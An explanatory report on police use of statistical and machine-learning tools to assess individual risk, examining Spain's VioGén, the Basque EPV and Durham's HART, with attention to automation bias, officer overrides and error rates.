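# Police use of AI to assess the risk individuals pose or face: human oversight and automation bias

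## What is police risk assessment of individuals, and where does AI enter it?

In a risk assessment of an individual, police estimate how likely that person is to suffer or cause a stated harm within a stated period, so that they can decide how to respond. Officers have long made such estimates from experience alone. Police, probation services and courts now also use checklists, statistical formulas and computer models that learn from past cases. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, cite estimates that more than 200 such tools are available to criminal justice agencies worldwide.

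Agencies generally describe these tools as advisory, so a person makes the decision and is accountable for it. Agencies therefore rely on that person to notice when the tool is wrong. How likely the person is to notice depends partly on what decision follows the assessment and partly on how the tool produces its result.

### Who the police assess, and what follows

Some assessments concern people who may be harmed. Domestic abuse is the most developed case in England and Wales. National guidance from the College of Policing, the police professional body, says officers should treat every domestic abuse case as high-risk until they have assessed it (*Risks and vulnerabilities*, 2015, last updated March 2026). The first officer to attend carries out a Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), a set of 18 questions for the victim, and grades the risk as standard, medium or high. A high grade should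 lead to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where police, health, housing and other services agree a plan to protect the victim. Victims in lower-graded cases receive much less help. Some forces pass a case to specialist officers only above a certain grade, and the College warns that a case wrongly graded as standard may not receive the intervention it needs.

For missing people, the risk grade sets the speed and scale of the search. The College of Policing's *Risk identification, assessment and management* (2016) has four levels. At very low risk, police may agree with the person who reported the disappearance to wait a reasonable time, and set a deadline for review. Low risk calls for proportionate enquiries, and medium risk for an active response by police and other agencies. High risk almost always means deploying officers immediately.

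Children at risk of exploitation are harder to identify because many do not see themselves as victims. The College of Policing's *Responding to child sexual exploitation* (2013) lists warning signs such as unexplained gifts, truancy and repeated absences from home. A child may be at risk without showing all of them, but concern should rise with the number of signs. The decision is whether to refer the child. For example, a safeguarding policy published by Crich Junior School in Derbyshire requires referral to both children's social care and the police.

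Other assessments concern people who may cause serious harm. When officers bring a suspect into custody, the custody officer assesses the danger the suspect poses to themselves and to others in the building. According to the College of Policing's *Detention and custody risk assessment*, this assessment determines how closely staff watch the suspect, from general observation up to close proximity, and the custody officer must review it at charge, when refusing or granting bail, and before release. There is no standard model for it. The risk of reoffending is a separate question that bears on release, bail and detention before trial. HART, the machine-learning tool that Durham Constabulary used between 2018 and 2021, assessed the risk of reoffending.

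For repeat offenders, the usual consequence is closer supervision. Under Integrated Offender Management (IOM), police and probation staff jointly manage prolific offenders. The Ministry of Justice's *National IOM Operational Guidance* (2025) defines the core group as people who have committed a neighbourhood crime, such as burglary or robbery, and who score highly on OGRS, a statistical scale for predicting reoffending. Staff can refer others using their professional judgement. A separate statutory framework, with its own meetings and risk management plans, covers those who pose the greatest risk of serious harm.

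### Structured judgement, formulas and learned models

A professional can reach a risk rating without any aid. The College of Policing calls this unstructured clinical judgement and describes it as the least accurate approach and open to the assessor's personal biases. The alternatives differ in how much of the professional's reasoning they replace.

In structured professional judgement, the officer works through set factors and then uses their own judgement to decide the rating. DARA is an example. The College of Policing states that it cannot be scored and that the officer must consider the answer to each question. The College's guidance on missing people also advises against any numerical scoring, because a single factor may justify an urgent response and a total can hide it.

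An actuarial tool uses a fixed statistical formula to turn recorded facts about a person into a score. Developers typically take past cases, measure how strongly each fact was associated with the outcome, and weight it accordingly. The tool adds up the weighted values and places the total in a risk band such as low, medium or high. The College of Policing regards this approach as more accurate than unstructured judgement, but inflexible and unable to account for the context of a case.

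A machine-learning tool uses a scoring rule that a computer has learned from past cases. HART used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree reaches its prediction through a series of questions about a person's record. This allows the model to pick up combinations of facts that a simple sum would miss. For example, a prior offence may mean something different at 19 than at 45. But it also makes the model harder to interpret than a regression formula, for which developers can report how much each factor contributes. Kent and colleagues argue that with tools like HART, even publishing the source code would not show how much weight each variable carries.

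These categories overlap in practice. Kent and colleagues class HART as an actuarial tool that uses machine learning. They also describe the Active Risk Management System, which all 43 forces in England and Wales use for registered sex offenders. Officers judge six risk factors and five protective ones, then combine those judgements with a score from a separate actuarial tool to produce a priority rating, which influences how often they visit the offender at home.

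People disagree about which of these count as artificial intelligence. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a RAND report for the US Council on Criminal Justice, adopts a broad definition to include older, rule-based risk tools. Elsewhere, however, it treats inference and learning, rather than static rules, as what makes a risk tool AI. A weighted checklist therefore counts as AI under the first definition but not the second.

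Whether a tool is labelled AI makes only a limited difference to human oversight. A paper form might give two points for a previous assault and three for a threat with a weapon, and convert five points into "medium". An officer using that form is in much the same position as one looking at the output of a random forest. In both cases, someone else fixed the rule beforehand, and the rule takes account of only certain facts. If the officer has seen something at the scene that the rule leaves out, he or she has to decide whether to depart from the result. The officer with the paper form can check the addition, but this helps only if he or she also asks whether the points make sense for this person. A simple rule can also be less accurate. Kent and colleagues report that checklists giving every factor the same weight perform notably worse on average than tools with weights drawn from data.

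Even a form without a score can end up being used as a prediction. Kent and colleagues make this point about DASH, an older domestic abuse checklist. It was meant to structure a conversation with the victim, but the resulting grade determined who received help.

### Precision, recall and base rate

A hypothetical example shows the errors an officer would need to catch. Suppose a force assesses 1,000 cases, 50 of which end in serious harm. The tool flags 35 of those 50 as high risk and misses the other 15. It also flags 190 of the 950 cases that do not end in serious harm.

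| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the predicted event is among everyone assessed, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Recall, which many studies call sensitivity, is the share of actual cases that the tool flagged, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged people to whom the event happened, here 35 out of 225, or about 16%. The 190 flagged people who came to no serious harm are false positives, and the 15 cases that the tool missed are false negatives.

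A recall of 70% sounds respectable and a precision of 16% sounds dreadful, but both describe the same tool. The gap comes largely from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless cases that the tool wrongly flags (190 out of 950, or 20%), then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* stays at 70% and *f* at 20%, precision depends on how common serious harm is. It rises to about 47% at a base rate of 20% and falls to about 3% at a base rate of 1%. Police tools often predict rare events, so most of their flags can be false positives even when the tools separate dangerous cases from harmless ones fairly well.

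Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The tool in the example is right in 795 of 1,000 cases. A tool that never flagged anyone would protect no one, but it would be right in 950.

The flags still have some use, since serious harm follows in about 16% of flagged cases and about 2% of the rest. Whether a 16% chance is enough to act on depends on the action. Kent and colleagues suggest that many false positives may be tolerable when a flag brings extra protection for a possible victim of domestic abuse, but intolerable when it keeps a suspect in detention before trial. They add that false positives also draw stretched specialists away from the cases that need them.

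Someone also has to choose the score at which a case becomes "high risk". Lowering it catches more of the 50 harmful cases but usually adds false positives. People with 29 and 30 points may fall into different bands and be treated differently though their risk is nearly the same, which is why Kent and colleagues call such thresholds "ultimately arbitrary".

The count in the table is less certain than it looks, because a flag prompts a response that can change the outcome. If officers protect a flagged victim and no attack follows, the records will show a false positive, but no one can tell from that case alone whether the tool was wrong or the protection worked. Officers therefore get rather poor feedback from experience about when to trust the tool.

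### The officer as a check on the tool

In the example, the officer has to recognise the 190 of 225 flagged cases in which no serious harm is coming, and find the 15 of 775 unflagged cases (roughly one in 52) in which it is. The officer can do neither by repeating the tool's calculation, but can contribute information that the tool lacks, such as a recent threat or, in an example from Kent and colleagues, the knowledge that a gang is actively targeting the person.

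Scholars disagree about how freely professionals should adjust a tool's result. As Kent and colleagues report, the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin argues that adjusting the result of a well-validated tool defeats its purpose, because professionals' intuitions often rest on factors the tool has already counted. Others, including Seena Fazel, a co-author of the paper, want the tool to remain an aid to professional judgement because it cannot capture everything about an individual. On either view, an override, meaning a human decision to replace the tool's score or recommendation with a different one, is easiest to defend when it rests on something the tool did not take into account. Slobogin's objection is strongest when an officer changes the score because of a previous conviction that the tool has already counted.

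But the officer has usually seen the tool's output, which may affect how he or she interprets the rest of the evidence. The central difficulty in relying on human oversight is that the person who is supposed to correct the tool can also be influenced by it.

The best-known form of that influence is automation bias, or following a tool's output when other available information should have led the person to question it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as unjustified trust in an automated system's suggestions and note that it is much older than current AI and has long been studied in aviation. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong flag. For example, a custody sergeant treats a detainee as dangerous although the papers on the desk show that the conviction behind the flag belongs to someone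 else. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no flag appeared, as happens if a victim describes being strangled but the officer makes no referral because the tool rates the risk as "standard".

Because that definition refers to "available information", an officer who follows a flag that later turns out to be a false positive has not necessarily shown bias. There may have been no reason to doubt the flag at the time. This makes automation bias difficult to prove from case files. Laux and Ruschemeier add that for many decisions nobody can say what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been.

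People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a tool's output even where following it would lead to better decisions. Low precision makes this more likely. An officer who has seen five out of six flags come to nothing may reasonably feel that the tool raises too many false alarms, and may stop responding to its flags even though they still identify the cases with eight times the risk.

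Selective adherence is following a tool mainly when its output fits what the person already believes. For example, an officer might accept high scores for suspects he already distrusts but dismiss the same scores for others. He is neither deferring to the tool nor ignoring it, so his overall rate of agreement with it could look acceptable. Warren and colleagues cite research on sentencing in which judges responded differently to a recommendation depending on whether it confirmed or challenged their prior beliefs. This pattern can narrow gaps between men and women while widening racial gaps.

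The damage these tendencies do depends on the tool's role in the decision. When the tool only advises on a single case, the officer is already considering the victim or suspect, reads the score alongside everything else, and has to make a decision whatever the score. The officer can still defer to the score too readily, but has the evidence needed to disagree with it.

A tool may instead set a default that the officer can change. In Spain's VioGén system for domestic abuse, the computed risk level stands unless the officer alters it, so an officer who does nothing accepts it. Changing it takes effort and often a written explanation. Kent and colleagues recommend that officers document and justify every override. This is a sensible guard against arbitrary changes, but it also makes accepting the computed risk level easier than changing it.

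Finally, a tool may determine which cases an officer sees at all. The OGRS score partly does this in Integrated Offender Management, where it helps to decide who enters the core group for joint supervision. A force that ranked everyone in its records and sent the top names to a specialist team would go much further. Warren and colleagues sort tools by whether they act alone, need human approval or merely support a decision. Even if a human had to approve every case such a tool put forward, most of its judgements could still go unexamined. In the example above, the team would receive 225 files and might weed out many of the false positives, but it would never open the other 775, including those of the 15 people the tool had missed.

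## How does Spain's VioGén system score domestic abuse cases, and do officers change its scores?

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for assessing and following up women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner. The Ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own forces. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, reported 109,410 active cases (cases police were still following) in September 2026. VioGén computes a default risk level for each one.

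The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an order to all police users, contains the current rules. It took effect on 30 June 2025, together with a rebuilt platform, VioGén-2.

### From the interview to the risk level

The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) describes a case scored by the previous version of VioGén. On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with a piece of it. At the police station, an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions in VioGén, such as whether the husband had used a weapon and whether he showed controlling behaviour. The system rated her risk as "low". The police accepted that rating, and Hemid went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

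The questions are on a form called the VPR, the Spanish initials for "police risk assessment". The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the Ministry's manual for that version, lists 35 indicators in five groups: the history of violence, the aggressor, the victim's vulnerabilities, the children, and aggravating circumstances. The indicators include an escalation of attacks or threats over the past six months, suicidal thoughts in the aggressor, and the victim's belief that he could kill her.

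The officer, never the victim, fills in the form. Under the 2025 instruction, the officer should check the victim's account against other sources, including witnesses, relatives, documents and the suspect, and should mark as few indicators as possible "not known". The officer must complete an assessment before the victim leaves the station. The officer then has up to 72 hours to redo it as information comes in, and only the last version goes to the court.

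Those hours matter because officers often learn little from the first interview. Hemid was tired and wanted to get home, according to a police report seen by The New York Times, and her neighbours said that no officer had interviewed them. A woman named Luz told the newspaper that she was repeatedly rated low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the whole story to officers, some of whom she knew. Her rating rose to extreme only after she worked with a specialist lawyer. The newspaper dates the extreme rating to 2019, when the Ministry also changed how VioGén calculates risk, so fuller information may not be the only reason for the rise.

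The calculation itself is simple. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes it in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* as a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₅*x*₃₅

VioGén adds up the weights of the indicators that the officer marks as present, then compares the total with fixed cut-off points to assign a risk level. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist who has long run VioGén's risk assessment, told the non-profit AlgorithmWatch that indicators count for more if research has linked them more closely to reoffending, but he declined to disclose the exact formula (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, 2020).

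Since March 2019, VioGén has also used a second calculation, the H-scale, to detect signs of lethal violence. It reassesses cases that the first formula rated at the lower and middle risk levels and can raise their rating automatically. López Ossorio said that after the scale was introduced, the number of extreme-risk cases rose and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. In its manual, the Ministry advises caution about the scale's validation results because lethal violence is hard to estimate.

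VioGén-2 is an actuarial tool that staff recalibrate from time to time. It does not learn from new cases, and under the instruction its cut-off points stay fixed while it runs. This does not settle whether EU law treats such a formula as AI.

### Officers may raise a score but not lower it

Accounts differ on how officers may change the risk level VioGén computes. The New York Times reports that police learn to overrule the system depending on the evidence, which suggests they can raise or lower a score. AlgorithmWatch mentions only increases.

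In the current version of VioGén, officers can raise the system's risk level but not lower it. The Ministerio del Interior's instruction allows an officer to change the result *al alza* (upwards) when signs that the form does not capture make this necessary to protect the victim. The same limit applies at every later reassessment. Confusion on this point probably comes from the instruction's opening pages, which refer only to "modifying" the result and describe the officer as taking the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system.

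The 2020 manual, which predates VioGén-2, also let officers correct scores only upward. Before that manual, at least some officers lowered scores. On 30 September 2020, Spain's National Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection that the Guardia Civil, one of the two national police forces, had given a woman who reported her husband (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", then the lowest level, without making further enquiries.

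The New York Times describes what may be the same case. Stefany González Escarraman's husband punched and choked her near Seville in 2016 and killed her about a month later. Her family won a ruling against the state in 2020. The newspaper attributes her "negligible" rating to VioGén, but if the two accounts concern the same woman, the officers produced that rating by overriding a higher one.

Under the present rule, officers can correct only one kind of error. In the earlier 1,000-case example, an officer could add protection for some of the 15 people the tool had missed but could not remove the flag from any of the 190 false positives. This is defensible where a missed case can end in a killing, but handling the false positives takes up police time that is already short. A police union told the newspaper that in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims.

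Officers can still lower a risk level indirectly. They decide which indicators to mark as present, and a later reassessment can produce a lower result. They also use their own judgement when closing a low-risk case. Under the general rule, they can close one only if they have spoken to the victim at least once, have reassessed her after the court declined to order protection, and are satisfied that the conditions for another attack are absent.

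### What each level brings

Police must immediately apply the measures for a case's risk level, which include those for all lower levels. The table lists the main measures under the 2025 instruction. The case numbers are Ministry statistics for the end of January 2026, from El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos* (2026).

| Level | Active cases | Next reassessment due | Main police measures |
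|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87,937 | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 | Safety advice, a 24-hour contact number, contact in person or by phone |
| Medium | 14,566 | Within 30 days | Occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school; an escort to court where there may be a risk; checks that the aggressor obeys court orders |
| High | 953 | Within 7 days | Frequent, random surveillance of the aggressor; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tracking device |
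| Extreme | 25 | Within 72 hours | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the aggressor |

About 85% of active cases are at the low level. Patrols begin at the medium level, so the override that matters for most women is from low to medium.

Police use a second form, the VPER, for reassessments. The 2020 version included signs of improvement, such as the aggressor keeping his distance, and asked the victim how she rated her own risk. Under the current rules, police must complete the first reassessment within 15 days of the initial assessment if the risk level is medium or above, or if a court has granted a protective measure in a low-risk case. After a new complaint or a breach of a court order, the officer uses the original VPR form again.

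Hemid got a restraining order a few days after the attack, so under the current timetable police would have had to reassess her case weeks before she died. Her family and friends said that her husband largely ignored the order, moved to within 500 metres of her and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police would do nothing because the score was low. A reassessment would have given officers a chance to ask about this, but the score would have changed only if they had asked and she had felt able to answer.

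The Ministry abolished the "not appreciated" risk level in VioGén-2 because serious assaults sometimes followed that rating. The "low" level now covers both the old "low" and "not appreciated" levels, so its figures are harder to compare with those from earlier years.

The questions are also due to change. In El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026), officials announced new indicators for digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. López Ossorio called strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence where there has been physical violence. He expected some older indicators to be dropped because they no longer mattered statistically. The officials promised the revision for 2026, but Borraz reported that December, in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026), that the caretaker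 Ministry was still preparing it and the next government would have to launch it. Until then, an officer who hears of an attempted strangulation has to consider whether the form reflects it and, if not, whether to raise the risk level by hand.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The best-known claim about VioGén is that officers keep the automatic score in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas repeats it in the summary of its audit and concludes that the system, in effect, decides which protection each woman gets. In 2024 officials gave The New York Times the same figure. Eticas and the officials may both have taken the number from the 2014 study, so the three sources may not be independent.

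The figure is the share of cases in which the recorded level matched the one the system computed. None of the three accounts gives the number of cases behind it, the forces involved, or how many of the changed scores were raised or lowered. The 2014 study also predates the H-scale, the 35-indicator form and VioGén-2. No newer count appears to be public. The January 2026 statistics, as reported by El Periódico de Ceuta, show how many cases stand at each level but not how many an officer moved there. The Ministry could presumably work this out from its own records.

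Because officers can raise VioGén's risk levels but not lower them, a high rate of agreement is less surprising. An officer who thinks a level is too high cannot change it and so counts as agreeing, and nobody can raise a rating that is already extreme. If officers changed a steady 5% of scores, they would have changed more than 350,000 of the more than 7.1 million assessments the Ministry had logged by January 2025, although nobody has shown that the rate was steady. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether officers weighed the evidence or accepted the score without doing so.

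### Repeat attacks and killings

Interior Ministry figures in The New York Times show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. The true shares are probably higher, since some women do not report a second time.

The risk levels are at least in the right order, but the 14% repeat rate among women at low risk is hard to interpret. According to the government, repeat attacks occur in roughly 15% of all gender violence cases, which is barely higher. The score may separate cases poorly, or patrols may prevent many attacks on the women with higher scores. The two percentages may also cover different periods. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without repeat rates for every level and some way to allow for the protection each woman received.

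The newspaper also reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial body published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the risk scores of 98 women whose current or former partners later killed them, and 55 of the 98 had scored negligible or low.

VioGén had placed the other 43 women, or 44%, at medium risk or above, so its recall for these killings was 44%. Whether that is good or bad depends on what share of all cases the tool put at those levels. If it had put 44% of all women there, choosing women at random would have done as well. The table shows how the same 55 deaths look under different assumptions.

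| Share of all cases scored negligible or low | Killings per case at medium or above, compared with the lower levels |
|---|---|
| 56% | About the same |
| 83% | Nearly 4 times as many |
| 95% | About 15 times as many |

The middle row is the most realistic, because the newspaper reported that 83% of active cases were rated at little risk in 2024. It is still a rough estimate, because that share comes from a single date, while the deaths span many years and several versions of the form. Protection may also have saved some women with high scores, which would make the tool look worse than it was.

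Because most women are rated low risk, even a fairly good tool will give low ratings to some who are later killed. *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (La Voz de Galicia, 2026) reports one such case, a 33-year-old killed in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga. In 2014, El Mundo published a leaked judicial document on 15 women killed that year after reporting their aggressor. According to AlgorithmWatch, 14 of them had been rated at low or non-specific risk. That figure, which predates the H-scale by five years, is harder to excuse. Fifteen deaths are too few for a firm conclusion, but a tool that could predict lethal risk at all should have rated more of these women higher.

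Very few of the women with higher scores were killed, whichever share is right. The Ministry counts 247 killings among 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007, or 0.03%. If 44% of those victims came from the 17% of women with higher scores, about one in 1,300 of the higher-scored women was killed, and no police force could permanently guard the whole group.

### The defence, and what an outside audit can reach

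In its defence, the Ministry told The New York Times that homicide is too rare to predict accurately. It also said that the risk scores of women who were killed are misleading, since some killings came more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. Both points are fair. But the Ministry also refused to release the scores of all 247 victims, so others could not redo the calculation without those cases.

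Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor who has advised VioGén from the beginning, wants people to judge it by how well it predicts new assaults. A 2017 study by López Ossorio and his team found an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a repeat assault scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These results are moderate to good, but they come from the system's developers. The AUC also measures only how well the formula ranks cases, not whether the cut-off for patrols is in the right place.

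The Ministry also calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women, and points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. Belén Crego, the official in charge, told La Voz de Galicia that killings of women had fallen by more than 20% since records began. Neither trend isolates the effect of the score. Of the 990 women killed by partners since 2007, 743 had never been in the system. The fall in repeat attacks is more relevant, but over 17 years it could also reflect changes in the courts, in policing or in what women report.

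Some people who work with the system still firmly believe it works. Ángeles Carmona, who heads the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence, described a man in Seville who wore a tracking wristband after VioGén had rated him high risk. Police saw the signal moving fast towards the victim's home and broke in as he was suffocating her with a pillow. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available. Four years later he told The New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear. Both remarks can be true, because few tools of this kind have good evidence behind them.

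Some critics object to rating any case as "low" risk. Carme Vidal Estruel, who speaks for a victims' association in Barcelona, argues that reporting an abuser is itself dangerous, because he sees that he is losing control. Others object that many of the police officers who fill in the form have little training in abuse. The 2004 law called for teams that included psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors. Spain set up several but cut back sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, so officers do most of this work without those specialists.

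Eticas offered the Ministry a free and confidential internal audit of the system several times from 2018 onwards, without result. In 2021 it began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, and it published the full report, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, in 2022. The auditors interviewed women who had been through the process and used public data to try to reconstruct the formula.

This method can reveal much about what goes into the score. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, often because they were in shock when they answered it. Only 35% knew their score, although the current instruction requires police to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it. These women may not be typical of everyone VioGén has assessed, but their accounts agree with those of Luz and Hemid.

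The method is less useful for assessing the formula itself. Eticas found that, among women who were later killed, those without children had systematically lower scores than mothers. One likely reason is visible on the form: three of the 35 indicators concern children, so a childless woman cannot score on them. But to know whether this underrates childless women's risk, an auditor would need the weights, and scores and outcomes for many cases, including those in which nothing happened.

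The same is true of its most serious allegation, that the system gives out only as many "extreme" ratings as the authorities can afford. For that to happen, the cut-offs would have to depend on budgets. The Ministry's 2025 instruction rules out cut-offs that shift as the system runs, but nobody outside can check how staff set them in the first place. There was a smaller step towards openness in November 2026, when Spain's Transparency Council gave the Ministry ten days to hand over the number of technical incidents in VioGén and VioGén-2, according to *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026). Those incidents are software faults, so counting them will not show how often the score was wrong.

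### The Basque tool and the judges who see its score

The Basque police use a different tool, the EPV. Its developers published its items, the cases they used to build it and its error rates at different cut-offs, so Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos could check far more from outside in *Judging the algorithm* (2022) than Eticas could with VioGén.

The EPV has 20 items, which a team of clinical psychologists chose from a list of 58 by comparing 1,081 men whose partners had reported them in 2005 and 2006. Of these men, 269 had committed severe violence and 812 less severe violence. At the recommended cut-off of 10 points, the tool flagged 48% of the severe group, or about 129 men. It also flagged 18% of the less severe group, nearly 150 men, so fewer than half of the men it flagged had committed severe violence. With a cut-off of 12, false positives would have fallen to 6%, but the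 tool would have caught only 29% of the severe cases.

The developers called their choice a "reasonable equilibrium". Valdivia and colleagues object that the two errors are not equally serious, since a missed case can lead to a woman's death. The figures also measure how well the items separate men by violence they had already committed, and they come from the same men the developers had used to select the items, so the items could well be worse at predicting future attacks. A 2010 revision gave some items more points, but its developers published no new error rates.

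As with VioGén, Basque officers can raise the rating but not lower it, and the result goes to court with the police report. Valdivia and colleagues warn that the judges who receive it have little training and know little about how the tool works. In a 2018 case, the tool rated a woman's former husband as low risk. He had not threatened to kill her, but he had stalked her and her daughter, walking around her home and ringing the entryphone. There were already complaints and a restraining order against him. The judge disregarded the rating and proposed another restraining order.

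VioGén's report to the court lists the answer to every indicator alongside the risk level, so a judge can see what the police marked as absent or unknown. It can also include a separate warning that the case may be lethal. But a judge may give a low score more weight than the police rules intend. After Escarraman reported her husband in 2016, she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused it, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record.

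## How did Durham's custody tool divide the decision between model and officer?

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge. Its forecasts of reoffending were meant to help custody officers decide what should happen to an arrested person next. Officers could depart from its forecasts in either direction, whereas Spanish police can only raise the risk level that VioGén computes.

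The force no longer uses HART, and published accounts differ on when it did. The University of Cambridge dates the installation to mid-2016, but at first officers could not see the forecasts. In May 2017, in the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, said HART had not yet affected any custody decisions and would probably go live within two or three months. Barnes later compared hidden forecasts with officers' own for people arrested up to October 2017, so officers may have begun seeing HART's forecasts later than she expected. Kent and colleagues give 2018 as the start, which fits this timeline if they mean when officers could first see the forecasts.

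Durham police probably stopped using HART in September 2020, the more precise of two reported dates. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, gives this date and reports that the force stopped because constantly refreshing the model and meeting ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. Kent and colleagues give 2021, as does the campaign group Fair Trials in the source they cite, *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*.

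### How 509 votes become one forecast

Barnes built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. A custody event is one suspect's stay in custody after an arrest, so the same person could appear several times. The model used 34 facts about each event, most of them about the suspect's criminal history. The rest included age, gender, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the suspect.

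HART was a random forest of 509 decision trees. Each tree learned from a random selection of the cases and of the 34 facts. When officers brought in a new suspect, every tree voted for one of three bands, and the band with the most votes became the forecast:

- High risk: a new serious offence within two years, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence.
- Moderate risk: a new offence within two years, but not a serious one.
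- Low risk: no new offence within two years.

A new "offence" could be just a new arrest. In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, a Cambridge master's thesis that Barnes supervised, Urwin (2016) examined three suspects whom HART would have rated low risk but who later counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action against two of them over the later alleged offence, and a court acquitted the third. Some of the people counted as HART's misses may therefore have done nothing serious.

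The forecast also doesn't show how close the vote was. For one of those three suspects, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. For another, 454 voted low. Both were forecast as low risk, so an officer who saw only the forecast could not have known that the first vote was nearly tied.

### The errors Durham preferred

Durham considered the worst error to be forecasting low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence. Barnes could give that error more weight when he built the random forest, but this would produce more false positives. On the data used to build the model, HART wrongly put 2.8 suspects in the high band for every serious offender it left out of it.

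Urwin then tested the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which Barnes had not used to build it. She ran each one through HART and checked what the suspect did over the next two years. The table shows the outcomes for each forecast, in rounded percentages calculated from her results.

| HART's forecast | Share of all events | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed |
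|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| Moderate | 51% | 10% | 64% | 27% |
| Low | 31% | 2% | 19% | 79% |
| All events | 100% | 12% | 48% | 40% |

An officer who saw a "high risk" rating should therefore have understood it to mean about a one-in-three chance of a serious offence. That is nearly three times the average for people in custody, so the warning had some value. But about two in three of these warnings were wrong about serious offending, partly because Durham had asked for a cautious model.

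The force and its partners publicised much higher figures. Barnes said HART was 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, and the BBC reported that low-risk forecasts were right 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88%. The 98% is the share of suspects forecast as low risk who did not go on to commit a serious offence. The forecast was that they would commit no offence at all, and only 79% of them did not. The 88% appears to be the share of high-risk suspects who committed any new offence, however minor.

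Serious offences followed about 1,765 of the 2013 custody events. HART rated 931 of these events high risk (a recall of 53%), about 726 moderate and only 108 low. The 98% figure leaves out the moderate ratings, so it does not mean that HART identified nearly all serious offenders.

Overall, 62.8% of the 2013 forecasts were right, compared with an estimated 68.5% when Barnes built the model. The share of serious offenders it correctly identified fell much further, from 73% to 53%. Urwin notes that recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham rose during the follow-up period, and argues that this made the model more cautious. Her figures only partly support that claim. HART's overestimates did grow faster than its underestimates across all three bands. But the model became less cautious at the boundary of the high band, where caution mattered most, with 2.2 false positives for every serious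 offender left out, down from 2.8.

### What the forecast decided

Custody officers in England and Wales can release a suspect on bail, keep them in custody, prosecute, take no further action, or deal with the offence out of court. Lawrence Sherman, the Cambridge criminologist who helped develop HART, suggested using it for decisions about bail and detention. But its main use was to help officers choose whom to refer to a programme called Checkpoint, and it did not decide who stayed in custody, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*.

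Checkpoint is a deferred prosecution scheme in which suspects avoid prosecution if they complete a rehabilitation programme that addresses the causes of their offending. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that a moderate-risk forecast made a suspect eligible. According to Fair Trials, a high-risk forecast ruled the suspect out.

This means a false positive could harm the suspect, whereas Urwin describes it mainly as a waste of police attention. In about 1,490 of the 2013 events, HART forecast high risk but the suspect went on to commit only lesser offences. Checkpoint was meant for these people, and with HART in use they could have lost their chance to avoid prosecution. The moderate band also included the 726 cases in which the suspect went on to commit a serious offence, so the forecast would have made some dangerous suspects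 eligible.

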